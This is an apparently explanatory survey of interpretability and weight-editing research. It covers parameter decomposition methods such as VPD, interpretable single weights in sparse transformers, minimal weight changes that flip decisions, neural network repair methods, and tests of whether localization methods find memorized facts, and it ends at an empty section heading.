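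APD uses gradients to estimate which components matter for each input, then trains those few to reproduce the network's output. It found the right components in three toy networks whose functions were known. But each component is as large as the whole network, so a hundred of them take a hundred times the memory. Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), uses rank-one parts like P and Q and trains a second network to estimate which parts matter for each input.

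Christensen and Smith (2025) extended SPD to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. Of the 96 active parts, two in the first layer responded only to Bryant's names and one responded only to "Woods". Suppressing the directions of these parts in the original model made the correct sport much less likely and had little effect on unrelated facts. But when prompted for the most famous athlete in golf, the model still output Tiger Woods, so they had removed the link from athlete to sport but not the reverse.

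### How VPD splits a language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) were the first to decompose a whole language model this way, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Their method is called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes each weight matrix as

W = u_1·v_1ᵀ + u_2·v_2ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term u·vᵀ is a rank-one part that takes an input x and adds (v·x)u to the output. The matrix Δ is the difference between W and the sum of the parts, so the parts and Δ always add up to exactly W. There can be more parts than W has rows or columns, so the decomposition can represent a layer that has more functions than neurons.

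Training starts from random parts and repeats these steps:

1. Run the original model on some text and record its activations and output.
2. Feed the activations to a second network, which gives every part an importance g between 0 and 1 at every position in the text. A value of 1 means the part has to stay, and 0 means it can go.
3. Multiply each part by g + (1 − g)·r, where r is between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 always stays complete, while a part with g = 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. The leftover Δ always has an importance of 0.
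4. Run the model with these altered matrices and measure the KL divergence from the original output.
5. Adjust the parts and the second network to reduce this divergence and several penalties.

VPD chooses r at random and also adversarially, by using gradient ascent to search for the values that do the most damage. Random removal tests the typical case but can miss rare combinations that change the output a lot.

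VPD differs from an ordinary mask because it requires the model to keep working under any combination of removals. Suppose one part raises the margin by 1 and another lowers it by 1. Removing both leaves the margin unchanged, so a mask could drop both, and they would look irrelevant. VPD also tries removing only one, which changes the margin, so it has to mark both as important.

The same requirement rules out decompositions that have a separate part for every training text, each reproducing the model's output on that text alone. Such a decomposition would give the right output when all other parts are removed, but it wouldn't explain how the model works. When the test restores some of the other parts, they interfere and the output is wrong.

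The training loss is a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Random reconstruction | Divergence from the original output when r is random |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Divergence when r is chosen to do the most damage |
| Importance | The sum of g^p over all parts and positions |
| Frequency | Parts that are important at many positions |
| Leftover | The squared entries of Δ |

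The importance term keeps the number of parts low. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At p = 0.4, an importance of 0.1 adds a penalty of about 0.4, so the method can lower the penalty by pushing small values all the way to zero.

The frequency term discourages using one part for two unrelated jobs. If a part is fully important at n positions, the term is proportional to n·log2(1 + n). Ignoring the constant factor, one part that is important at 500 positions contributes 500 × 8.97 = 4,484, while two parts that are important at 250 positions each contribute 3,986 in total. Splitting the part therefore lowers the frequency term and leaves the importance term unchanged.

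### How well the parts reproduce the model

The test model had four layers and 67 million weights. VPD split its 24 matrices into 38,912 possible parts, of which about 10,000 stayed in use. On average, 205 of these had an importance above zero at each position. The number in use barely changed when VPD was run with between half and four times as many possible parts, so the method was not using parts just because they were available.

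The loss on new text measures how much of the model's ability the parts preserve. To make differences in loss easier to interpret, the last column gives the fraction of its training that the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| Weights in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the parts, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
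| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The small rise from 2.71 to 3.02 returns the model to an early stage of its training. The important parts produce similar text but leave out much of what the model learned later.

Adversarial removal is a harder test because it searches for damaging values of r. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts can therefore destroy the model's output.

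Bushnaq and colleagues want the parts to be more robust than this, but they argue that complete robustness would be too strict. Suppose 1,000 unused parts each add noise to a score, half of them +0.01 and half −0.01. The noise cancels out, but an adversary that removes only the negative parts raises the score by 5, even though the network uses none of these parts. VPD's test makes this attack harder by applying the same r to every text in a batch, so the adversary can't tune its choice to one text. Nobody knows how much robustness is enough. For now, a researcher who plans to remove a set of parts should test that combination, even if the method marked them all as unimportant.

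### What VPD found inside the model

Some of the parts combine weights from several attention heads. One head in the second layer attends mostly to the previous token, and other heads in that layer do so less strongly. VPD found one part of the query matrix and one part of the key matrix that produce this behaviour across the heads. Ablating the query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating other query parts had little effect. Ablating one head at a time would have removed only a portion of this function each time.

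An ordinary mask also gave a misleading result on this model. After the text "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. A search that removed all the unimportant parts together found that only 14 parts were needed to predict ">". Those 14 parts failed completely when an adversary could restore some of the removed parts. A search that included adversarial removal kept many more parts.

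The team then ablated one group of parts from this larger set, those that write the output of attention in the second layer. In the original model, this lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. In the reduced model, with adversarial removal of the other parts, the probability fell to 0.021. But when the team removed all the other parts completely, the same ablation left the probability at about 1. A researcher who tested only that last model would have concluded that the group was irrelevant.

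### Rewriting one part by hand

A part that reads one direction and writes another can be edited by changing what it writes. The team tried this on the model's predictions of emoticons, such as ":)" and ":D". Six parts in one matrix responded mainly to the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They took one of these and replaced its output vector u with a vector that raises the score of "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o". (They had to point the new vector away from "o", because the number v·x is negative at these positions and reverses its direction.)

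For comparison, the team trained LoRA edits to the same matrix. With 10 examples, LoRA changed the tokens around emoticons less than the hand edit did, but it changed other text more. With 947 examples, it did better on both. The hand edit shows that the part can control emoticons, but it was no more precise than training with enough data. The team chose emoticons because the model seemed to have parts devoted to them, so other behaviours may be harder to edit.

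### Decomposing only what chosen inputs use

Splitting a whole model takes a lot of compute. Judging by its published dimensions, the network that estimates importance has roughly 500 million weights, several times as many as the model it was used on. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) reduced the compute needed by recovering only the parts the model uses on a chosen set of inputs.

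Training on those inputs alone is not enough. If a layer only receives multiples of (1, 1), any matrix that gives the right output for (1, 1) fits the data, whatever it does to (1, −1). Removing a part found this way could then damage the model's output on other text. Their method therefore trains on chosen text and ordinary text together. On the chosen text, an adversary can remove any amount of the leftover Δ, so the rank-one parts must be sufficient without it. On ordinary text, Δ stays complete and provides the computation that the chosen text doesn't need. The importance penalty applies to both kinds of text, which discourages the parts from becoming active on ordinary text when they aren't needed.

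They applied this to CSS, the code that controls how web pages look, in the model from the VPD study. The method used about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and found 1,638 parts. A model with only these parts behaved much like the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6. On other programming languages and English, the divergence was 2 or more, and the reduced model often repeated one word, such as "the". Removing selected parts that were rarely active outside CSS damaged the model's predictions for CSS but not for other languages.

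Vigouroux and Sharkey made their most precise edits in a larger model, with 12 layers and 85 million weights, not counting those that represent tokens. They decomposed it on the beginnings of "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", the lines Python programmers usually use to load these two libraries, and found 248 parts. Removing the parts specific to one line stopped the model from completing that line, while the KL divergence on other text stayed below 0.01. Removing parts found by a decomposition that did not include ordinary text had much larger side effects.

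They also swapped the output vectors within two pairs of parts, one in an attention layer and one in a block of neurons. The model then completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", and its behaviour changed very little on most other text. This successful swap is stronger evidence than a successful removal, because the method trains the parts to be removable but not to be swappable. However, these were short, memorised phrases, and more general knowledge may be much harder to isolate.

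The parts can vary between runs. When Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed their model from two different random starting points, the similarity between matching vectors averaged only about 0.5, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Targeted decompositions of the numpy and pandas lines agreed better, especially on what each part reads, but they merged parts that are always active together on the chosen text. In the four-layer model, the targeted method found 77 parts for the two lines, compared with the 1,708 that the full decomposition uses for the same text.

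Both methods can also miss redundant parts. If either of two parts is enough, the importance penalty favours keeping one and ignoring the other. Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for missed backups by removing each part twice, once from the full model and once from a model with only the active parts. A part that matters only in the second case probably has a backup among those the method left out. They found such parts in the CSS decomposition but not in the numpy and pandas one. Someone who wants to erase a fact completely would have to find these backups too.

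### Explaining single weights in sparse models

Another way to get simpler units is to train a model in which most weights are zero. Each neuron in these weight-sparse transformers has only a few connections, so a single weight serves fewer functions. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested how many of the nonzero weights have a simple explanation.

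For each weight they sampled, they zeroed it in a copy and found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read these passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, each as a short Python function. One rule, for example, was that the current word is "import" or "from". They then scored each rule:

- recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight active only where the rule holds − original loss) ÷ (loss with the weight zeroed everywhere − original loss)
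- inverse = the same calculation with the weight active only where the rule does not hold

Suppose the original loss is 2.000 and zeroing the weight raises it to 2.010. Restoring the weight where the rule holds lowers the loss to 2.001, so recovery is 1 − 0.001/0.010 = 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.009, so the inverse is 0.1. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim required a recovery of at least 0.75 and an inverse of at most 0.25. A rule that held at every position would have a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0, so they also rejected rules that held at more than half of all positions.

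To rule out chance fits, they tested the best rule for each weight on ten new pieces of text and counted the weight only if the rule's average score was reliably high. The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | On the text used to write the rule | On one new text | Reliably, over ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
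| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Without the new texts, the dense models would have seemed far easier to explain than they are. The two models trained on simple stories give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Sparsity raised the rate from 1.5% to 9.6%. Part of the difference is because single weights in the dense models rarely changed the loss much, which leaves less to explain and makes the scores noisier. But the sparse models still had higher rates among weights with effects of similar size.

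Researchers can also find details in single weights that they would miss by looking only at a neuron's activity. In the Python model, one neuron responds mostly to numbers, but its nine nonzero input weights have separate rules, including ones for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

The rates are probably too low for some weights because the rules could only refer to nearby tokens. For example, a weight that responds to any mention of a person would count as unexplained. The rates also depend on which language model writes the rules. Using a different one changed the results by up to 30 percentage points, although the four models stayed in the same order. A successful rule describes when a weight affects the output, but not what the weight contributes to the computation there.

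## Finding the smallest weight change that moves a decision boundary

A researcher can choose one of a network's decisions and look for the smallest weight change that would reverse it, rather than ablating a chosen weight and measuring the effect on decisions. The size of that change shows how close the network is to deciding differently, and the same calculation can correct a mistake without retraining. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) states the problem for a set of inputs that a network with weights θ gets wrong, where the task is to find the smallest change δ such that a network with weights θ + δ gets them all right.

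### Dividing the margin by the gradient

The gradients behind the first-order score can also estimate the smallest change to a weight w. The decision switches once the change d, multiplied by ∂m/∂w, cancels the margin m, so d needs a size of about

|d| = |m| ÷ |∂m/∂w|

In the small network at (1.5, 1), the margin is 1.

| Weight | Value | ∂m/∂w | Change that brings the margin to zero | Share of the weight |
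|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 1 | 3 | −1/3 | 33% |
| u1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 50% |
| w2 | 1 | −1 | +1 | 100% |
| u2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 100% |

All four estimates are exact because both neurons stay active throughout. Of the four weights, w1 needs the smallest change because the network multiplies it by both x1 = 1.5 and u1 = 2.

If several weights can change at once, their changes d1, d2 and so on only have to satisfy d1·g1 + d2·g2 + … = −m, where each g is the gradient of m with respect to the matching weight. Many combinations do, and which one is smallest depends on how we measure the size of a change.

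| Measure of size | Smallest size | Value at (1.5, 1) | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the absolute changes | margin ÷ largest gradient | 0.33 | w1 alone |
| Square root of the sum of squares | margin ÷ length of the gradient vector | 0.29 | all four, w1 most |
| Largest single change | margin ÷ sum of the absolute gradients | 0.17 | all four equally |

The last two values are slightly too small because the estimate ignores that the weights multiply each other. For example, the changes for 0.29 leave a margin of 0.024. Recomputing the gradients and taking another small step removes almost all of it.

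The choice of measure matters much more in a large model. If a million weights have gradients of the same size, spreading the change evenly moves each weight by only a millionth of what one weight would need alone. The smallest change by either of the last two measures therefore involves nearly every weight, so it gives little information about any of them, and rounding to bfloat16 might erase it. To get a useful answer, a researcher has to limit how many weights can change or minimize the sum of absolute changes.

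Like the first-order score, the estimate fails where the gradient is zero. At (0.4, 1), neuron a is inactive and the margin is −1, so according to the formula, no change to w1 would bring the margin to zero. But raising w1 from 1 to 2.5 activates the neuron and does bring the margin to zero, and any further increase changes the network's answer to A.

### An exact formula for one layer

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, derive the smallest change exactly when only one layer's matrix W can change. Let z be the vector of activations that enters the layer, and let r be the change in the layer's output that would produce the desired scores. For a single input, the smallest change is

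ΔW = r·zᵀ ÷ |z|²

The smallest change has size |r| ÷ |z|, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. In the last layer of the small network, z is (1, 1) and r is −1, so u1 and u2 each fall by 0.5. This change has size 0.71 and brings the margin to 1.5 − 1.5 = 0.

This is a rank-one change, like those described earlier. If the goal is to alter the scores of five inputs and leave those of other chosen inputs alone, the change has rank at most five. An exact solution may not exist, because two inputs that produce the same activations at a layer will always get the same answer, whatever happens to that layer's weights.

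The formula requires working backwards from the desired scores to the layer's output. Later layers with ReLU can make this impossible to do uniquely, and the result is then only an upper bound on the smallest change. Evans and Tanner also give a lower bound that holds for changes to any number of layers:

size of the change ≥ margin ÷ (√2 × L)

Here L is a limit on how fast the scores can change as the weights change. A researcher who knows L can guarantee that no edit below a certain size will reverse the decision. The gradient estimate can't guarantee this. Researchers have used the bound to show how far a model can be compressed before the compression could activate a hidden backdoor.

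### Tracing the boundary over many inputs

Evans and Tanner illustrate the problem with a classifier that has two inputs and four classes. As they increase the change to its last layer, the boundary moves until it reaches a chosen point. Every other point it crossed on the way has also changed class.

The small network's boundary starts as x2 = 2·x1 − 1. Lowering u1 by 1, raising w2 by 1 or lowering u2 by 1 all produce the same new boundary, x2 = x1 − 0.5. Lowering w1 by 1/3 produces x2 = (4/3)·x1 − 1. Both new boundaries pass through (1.5, 1) but have different slopes. The input (1, 0.4) keeps the answer A after the edit to u1 but changes to B after the edit to w1. The input (2.5, 2.2) changes to B after the edit to u1 but keeps the answer A after the edit to w1.

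Over the square where both inputs are between 0 and 3, the edit to u1 changes 24% of the answers and the edit to w1 changes 21%. The change to w1 is a third as large but has nearly as many side effects.

For a network with more inputs, the simplest check is to run the original and the copy on a large set of examples that played no part in choosing the edit, and list those on which the sign of the margin differs. To see how far the boundary moved, a researcher can take an input with answer A and one with answer B and search the straight line between them:

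```python
def crossing(margin, x_a, x_b, steps=20):
    low, high = 0.0, 1.0      # margin > 0 at x_a and < 0 at x_b
    for _ in range(steps):
        mid = (low + high) / 2
        if margin(x_a + mid * (x_b - x_a)) > 0:
            low = mid
        else:
            high = mid
    return low
```

On the line from (1.5, 0) to (1.5, 3), the function returns 0.67 for the original network and 0.33 after the edit to u1, so the boundary moved from x2 = 2 to x2 = 1. The function finds only one crossing, so it helps to first check a few dozen evenly spaced points for others. Repeating the search for many pairs shows where the boundary moved most. For text, which has no such straight lines, a researcher can write a series of prompts that vary one detail step by step, such as the income in a loan application, and compare the margins.

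### Choosing weights and searching for new values

Software engineers have studied these edits as a form of program repair. They usually have some inputs that the network gets wrong and others that it gets right, and they want to correct the errors without breaking anything else.

Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a method called Arachne, which considers only the weights of the last layer. It gives each of these weights two scores on the misclassified inputs:

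- the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight
- the forward impact, which is the weight times the activation it multiplies

Arachne keeps the two scores separate because a weight with a high forward impact may not be responsible for the error. It takes the weights with the highest gradients and drops any that another weight at least matches on both scores and exceeds on one. The remaining weights are called the Pareto front. Suppose the small network's answer A at (1.5, 1) is a mistake. The loss gradients for u1 and u2 have the same size, 0.73, but the forward impact is 2 for u1 and 1 for u2, so Arachne would select only u1. It would not consider w1, the weight that needs the smallest change, because w1 is in an earlier layer.

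Arachne then looks for new values with particle swarm optimisation. Each "particle" is a list of candidate values for the selected weights. The particles move repeatedly towards the best values they have found themselves and the best that any particle has found. Arachne rates each candidate by

(errors corrected + 1) ÷ (loss on the errors + 1) + (correct answers kept + 1) ÷ (loss on the correct answers + 1)

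In a network trained on CIFAR-10, Arachne's edits reduced the most common type of error by 27.5% and disturbed other behaviour less than retraining did. But Arachne doesn't search for the smallest change. Its rating of candidate edits doesn't penalise large changes, and the particles in its search start from random values typical of the layer instead of the trained ones.

Arachne also selects weights using only the errors, so it can choose weights that many correct answers depend on. *NeuRecover* (Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2022) uses the network's training history to avoid this. It compares the final network with the version from one training round earlier to find inputs that went from right to wrong and inputs that went from wrong to right. It then selects weights that changed a lot in that round and rank high on both of Arachne's scores for the inputs that got worse. It leaves out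 weights that also rank high on both scores for the inputs that improved. On three image collections, it often broke fewer than a quarter as many correct answers as Arachne, and sometimes only a tenth.

Many companies don't keep the earlier versions of a network, so Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler version of the repair method, NeuRecoverLite, in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*. It selects the weights that rank high on both scores for failed inputs, then leaves out those that also rank high on both for passed inputs. B-TAP uses the same kind of set difference to protect general abilities.

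They applied it to a classifier of car images at Fujitsu, running each of 66 combinations of settings ten times. For partly hidden cars, they could keep overall accuracy from falling, but the classifier got some images wrong that it had previously got right. For front and rear views, they also avoided these new errors, but the overall improvement was small. When they allowed no new errors in the training or test images, they could correct very few mistakes, sometimes one or none.

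Using more correct examples during the search unexpectedly led to more new errors. The rating included the share of correct answers kept, multiplied by 6, so breaking one of 500 answers lowered the rating by 0.012, while breaking one of 1,000 lowered it by 0.006. A researcher who enlarges the set of protected examples may therefore have to raise the penalty for breaking each one.

In *FairFLRep*, Openja, Arcaini and colleagues (2025) adapted this approach to unfair decisions by selecting weights that contribute to different error rates for groups such as men and women.

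### Solving for the change instead of searching

*NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) treats the changes to a few weights suspected of causing errors as unknowns in a set of constraints. The constraints require the changes to correct the network's errors and preserve its correct answers, and a solver searches for values that satisfy them all.

One example is a network with two layers of two neurons. On every input that it correctly assigns to class 0, the first neuron in the second layer is off and the other is on. On the input (1.5, 2), both neurons are on, the two classes tie, and the network wrongly assigns the input to class 1. Changing one weight from −1.5 to −1.9 turns the first neuron off. The scores become 13.3 for class 0 and 10.5 for class 1, and the four other inputs keep their classes.

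This approach fails at (0.6, 1), where the network wrongly outputs 0 although its neurons already have the on-off pattern for class 1. Usman and colleagues instead raise a weight in the last layer from 1.5 to 1.6, which lifts the score for class 1 from 5.62 to 5.95, just above the 5.91 for class 0. Raising the weight by 0.1 raised the score by 0.33, so the gradient is 3.3. The initial gap between the scores was 0.29, so the formula gives a smallest sufficient change of about 0.29 ÷ 3.3 = 0.09.

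For real image classifiers, they solve a separate problem for each class and then combine the resulting networks. This raised accuracy by up to 45.56 percentage points on images that triggered a backdoor and 10.40 points on images altered to fool the network. The gain on ordinary images was only 0.20 points.

### Fixing which neurons are active

Solving such constraints exactly is slow because changing a weight can switch neurons on or off. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this by using two copies of the network. The first keeps the original weights and determines which neurons are active. The second has its weights changed and computes the output using the first copy's on-off pattern. With the pattern fixed, the output is a linear function of the weights in any one layer. Linear programming, a standard method for minimising a quantity under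 linear constraints, can then find the smallest change to that layer that satisfies the constraints, or prove that there is none.

Their worked example has one input, x. For positive inputs, it computes

- h2 = ReLU(x)
- h3 = ReLU(x − 1)
- y = −h2 + h3

A third neuron, h1, is active only for negative inputs. The network outputs −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. The goal is an output between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5, and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5.

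Let Δ2 and Δ3 be the changes to the weights that multiply x in h2 and h3, and Δ4 the change to the constant in h3. Only h2 is active at x = 0.5, while both neurons are active at x = 1.5, so the new outputs are

- at x = 0.5: −0.5 − 0.5·Δ2
- at x = 1.5: −1 − 1.5·Δ2 + 1.5·Δ3 + Δ4

The output at 0.5 has to fall to −0.8 or below, so Δ2 must be at least 0.6. Setting Δ2 to 0.6 lowers the output at 1.5 to −1.9, so that output then has to rise by 1.7. A unit of Δ3 raises it by 1.5 and a unit of Δ4 by only 1, so the smallest change uses Δ3 alone, with Δ3 = 1.7 ÷ 1.5 = 1.133. The smallest sum of absolute changes is therefore 0.6 + 1.133 = 1.733, and the outputs become exactly −0.8 and −0.2.

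These new weights do not work in an ordinary copy of the network, where h3 would be ReLU(2.133·x − 1). It would already be active at x = 0.5, and the output there would be −0.733, above the limit of −0.8. With two copies, h3 stays off until x reaches 1, then jumps from 0 to 1.133, which raises the output from −1.6 to about −0.47. A researcher studying the original architecture therefore has to test the new weights in an ordinary copy before treating them as a solution.

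The method also works for infinitely many inputs, such as every point on a line. With ReLU, the output along a line consists of straight pieces, so checking the ends of each piece is enough. In the example, suppose the output should stay between −0.8 and −0.4 for all x from 0.5 to 1.5. The algorithm checks x = 0.5, x = 1 (from both sides) and x = 1.5. The smallest solution is a single change, Δ2 = −0.2, which gives outputs of −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7 at these points.

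Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the method on three networks. The first was an image classifier with 727,626 weights that had correctly classified only 18.6% of a set of 752 photographs. Repairing the best layer made it classify all 752 correctly and lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points, compared with 13.4 to 15.4 points for fine-tuning.

In the second, they required a digit classifier to give the right answer at every point on 100 lines, each running from a clear image to a foggy version of it. Repairing the last layer raised accuracy on other foggy digits from 19.5% to 65.5% and lowered it on clear ones by 5.9 points. Fine-tuning with good settings reached 79.5% on foggy digits and lost only 3.2 points on clear ones, but it couldn't guarantee the answers along the lines. With other settings, fine-tuning lowered accuracy on clear digits by 31.4 points.

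The third network advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. Repairing it on ten planes of inputs took 21 seconds. The repair also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 other unsafe cases and broke none of the 5,466 correct answers tested.

### Ranking layers and neurons by Shapley value

*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair method called SHARPEN. It chooses which neurons to adjust using approximate Shapley values, computed in one backward pass. To repair a backdoor, it compares the neurons' Shapley values in the faulty model with those in a clean model on the same triggered image. It ranks the layers by their average difference, then ranks the neurons within the highest-ranked layers. An evolutionary search adjusts the weights of the top neurons, learning which changes work well together.

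To test the ranking, they ran the same search on the top-ranked neurons, on random neurons and on the bottom-ranked ones. The table shows how much each repair reduced the fault, with the change in accuracy in brackets.

| Fault | Top-ranked | Random | Bottom-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in an image classifier | 99.1% (−0.6%) | 0.5% (−1.5%) | 0.1% (−0.1%) |
| Altered images that fool the classifier | 95.0% (−0.7%) | 0.5% (−0.7%) | 0.7% (−0.1%) |
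| Racial unfairness in income predictions | 90.8% (−2.4%) | 36.4% (−1.5%) | 16.7% (−3.1%) |

For the two image faults, the choice of neurons clearly mattered, since the search achieved almost nothing on other neurons. The unfairness result is less clear because adjusting random neurons removed over a third of the fault. Even the image results show only that the top neurons are good places to repair. The backdoor method also needs a clean version of the same model, which someone who finds a backdoor in a downloaded model may not have.

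### A small change that breaks another answer

Majd, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization*, give an example in which correcting one input breaks another. With inputs x0 and x1, their network amounts to

- h0 = ReLU(0.2·x0 + x1 + 0.2)
- h1 = ReLU(0.01·x0 + x1 − 0.11)
- m = −0.5·h0 + 3·h1 + 0.8

At (9, 0), the margin is −0.2, but it should be positive. Raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.02 changes the margin to 0.01 and corrects the answer. According to the paper, this change reverses a correct answer at (100, 20). That doesn't follow from the printed weights, but the reversal does happen at (100, 2), where the margin goes from −1.63 to 1.37.

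The edit adds 0.01·x0 to the input of h1, which is 0.09 at the first point and 1 at the second. A change just large enough to correct one answer can therefore overturn another that had a much larger margin. So Majd and colleagues minimise both the size of the change and the network's loss on its original training data, with the correction as a constraint.

A guarantee for chosen examples doesn't solve this problem. *Incorrect by Construction* (2020) describes a small change to a digit classifier's biases that forced it to assign prescribed labels to eleven chosen images, but the guarantee covered only those images.

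### Confining the change to a region

In *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, Fu and Li (2021) argue that the size of a weight change is a poor measure of how much a network's behaviour changes, because changing even one weight can affect outputs across the whole input space. They leave the original weights unchanged and add a small patch network that acts almost only on the region of inputs where the network is faulty.

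The paper's example is y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2), with z1 = x1 + 2·x2 − 1 and z2 = 2·x1 − x2. The output should stay between 0 and 2 when both inputs are between 0 and 1, but at (0.9, 0.9) it is 2.6. The output exceeds 2 only in the region where both neurons are active, and there it equals 3·x1 + x2 − 1. Adding p = −0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 lowers the largest output in that region from 3 to the upper limit of 2. At (0.9, 0.9), the output falls to 1.7.

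To confine this correction, they build another function, g, which is 1 inside the region and falls quickly to 0 outside it. The repaired network is

y + ReLU(p + g − 1) − ReLU(−p + g − 1)

Inside the region, g = 1 and the two added terms together equal p. Further away, g = 0 and both terms are zero, because the absolute value of p is never more than 1. The correction is partial only in a narrow strip around the region.

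Inside the region, the patch also changes outputs that were already acceptable. For example, it lowers the output at (0.6, 0.6) from 1.4 to 0.8. At (0.2, 0.4), it lowers the output from 0 to −0.3, which creates a small violation of the lower limit. Because the patch works by adding neurons, it provides no evidence about which original weights produced the fault.

### Why the cheapest change may be in the wrong place

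In the network of Majd and colleagues, changing the weight from 0.01 to 0.02 is close to the smallest single-weight change that corrects the answer. A value of 0.0196 would be enough, a change of less than 0.01, while any other weight would have to change by at least 0.044. The correction works by activating neuron h1, which is inactive at (9, 0). Because h1 contributes nothing to the wrong answer, ablating it would leave the margin at −0.2. The gradient for the changed weight is also zero at this input, so a gradient-based search would miss it.

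The size of the required change also depends on the scale of the weights, which can vary without affecting what a network computes. In the small network, suppose we multiply w1 and the constant 0.5 by 10 and divide u1 by 10. Neuron a's output becomes ten times larger, but its contribution to the margin stays the same for every input. At (1.5, 1), w1 would now have to change by 3.33 instead of 0.33, and u1 by 0.1 instead of 1. The weight that needs the smallest change is now u1, although the network's decisions are all the same.

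Measuring each change as a share of the weight avoids this problem, since the shares stay at 33% for w1 and 50% for u1. It can also reverse which of two changes counts as smaller. In the other network, raising one weight from 0.01 to 0.0196 nearly doubles it, while lowering another, which is 0.2, by 22% has the same effect on the answer.

Evans and Tanner's formula shows the same dependence for whole layers. If two layers need the same change in output but the activations entering one are twice as large, that layer needs only half the weight change. Ranking layers by how small a weight change they need therefore partly ranks them by the size of their input activations.

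Sotoudeh and Thakur could correct the image classifier's answers for up to 400 photographs by changing the weights in any one of the ten layers they tried. Being able to correct the errors by changing a layer was therefore no evidence that the errors arose there. For all 752 photographs, they still found a solution in seven layers, proved that two had none, and ran out of time searching the other. Changes to later layers generally did less damage to the classifier's other answers.

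## Checking whether the weights found are the right ones

Suppose a search picks out 1,000 weights as the place where a model stores a fact. Ablating them can show whether the model can produce the fact without them, but not how many others the search missed, because nobody knows which weights store the fact. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that comparing the list with one from another method only measures whether the two methods agree, and both could be wrong. A better test is to write information into weights chosen in advance and then check whether the search finds them.

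### Writing a fact into known weights

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) tested search methods on models in which they already knew which weights stored a sentence. They used 156 sentences about things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and language models trained on older text. For each sentence, they picked 0.1% or 1% of a model's neurons at random and trained only the output weights of those neurons until the model had memorised the sentence. Then they ran five search methods on the trained model and counted how many of the chosen neurons each method found.

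Their second test used passages that the models had memorised during ordinary training, meaning that the model could continue the first 32 tokens with the next 48 almost word for word. They removed the neurons that each method selected for one passage, then measured accuracy on that passage and on the other memorised ones. The table gives the results for Pythia-2.8B. In the first test, 0.1% of the neurons held the new sentence, and the methods could select either 0.1% or 0.5%. In the second test, the methods selected 0.5%.

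| Search method | Trained neurons found, selecting 0.1% | Trained neurons found, selecting 0.5% | Fall in accuracy on the passage (points) | Fall on other passages (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask pushed towards 0 or 1 | 48.5% | 86.7% | 53.2 | 10.5 |
| Mask that allows fractions | 48.3% | 73.9% | 45.1 | 7.0 |
| Size of each neuron's contribution | 21.6% | 52.5% | 25.5 | 6.1 |
| Gradients averaged along a path | 18.0% | 30.2% | 30.3 | 2.1 |
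| Zeroing one neuron at a time | 16.5% | 26.6% | 25.9 | 2.5 |
| Random choice | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

All five methods did much better than chance, but their lists were far from exact. The best mask found 86.7% of the trained neurons only when it selected five times as many neurons as had been trained, so about 83% of its selection was wrong. Zeroing one neuron at a time measures each neuron's effect exactly, but it missed most of the trained neurons. Chang and colleagues think the masks did better because they learn to remove many neurons together.

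A method may score low in the first test partly because training changed some of the chosen neurons without making them useful. A good search would correctly leave those neurons out. Chang and colleagues reduced this problem by training fewer neurons, which makes the model more likely to use all of them. The best mask found 34.3% of the chosen neurons when 1% of neurons were trained to hold the sentence, and 48.5% when 0.1% were.

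The second test can show that a set of neurons is not specific to one passage. In GPT-2 XL, removing the neurons selected for one postal address also damaged other addresses, and the same happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. The search may have been imprecise, or the model may use the same neurons for related passages. The first test can't distinguish these explanations, because each model had learned only one new sentence.

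### Erasing information and overriding it

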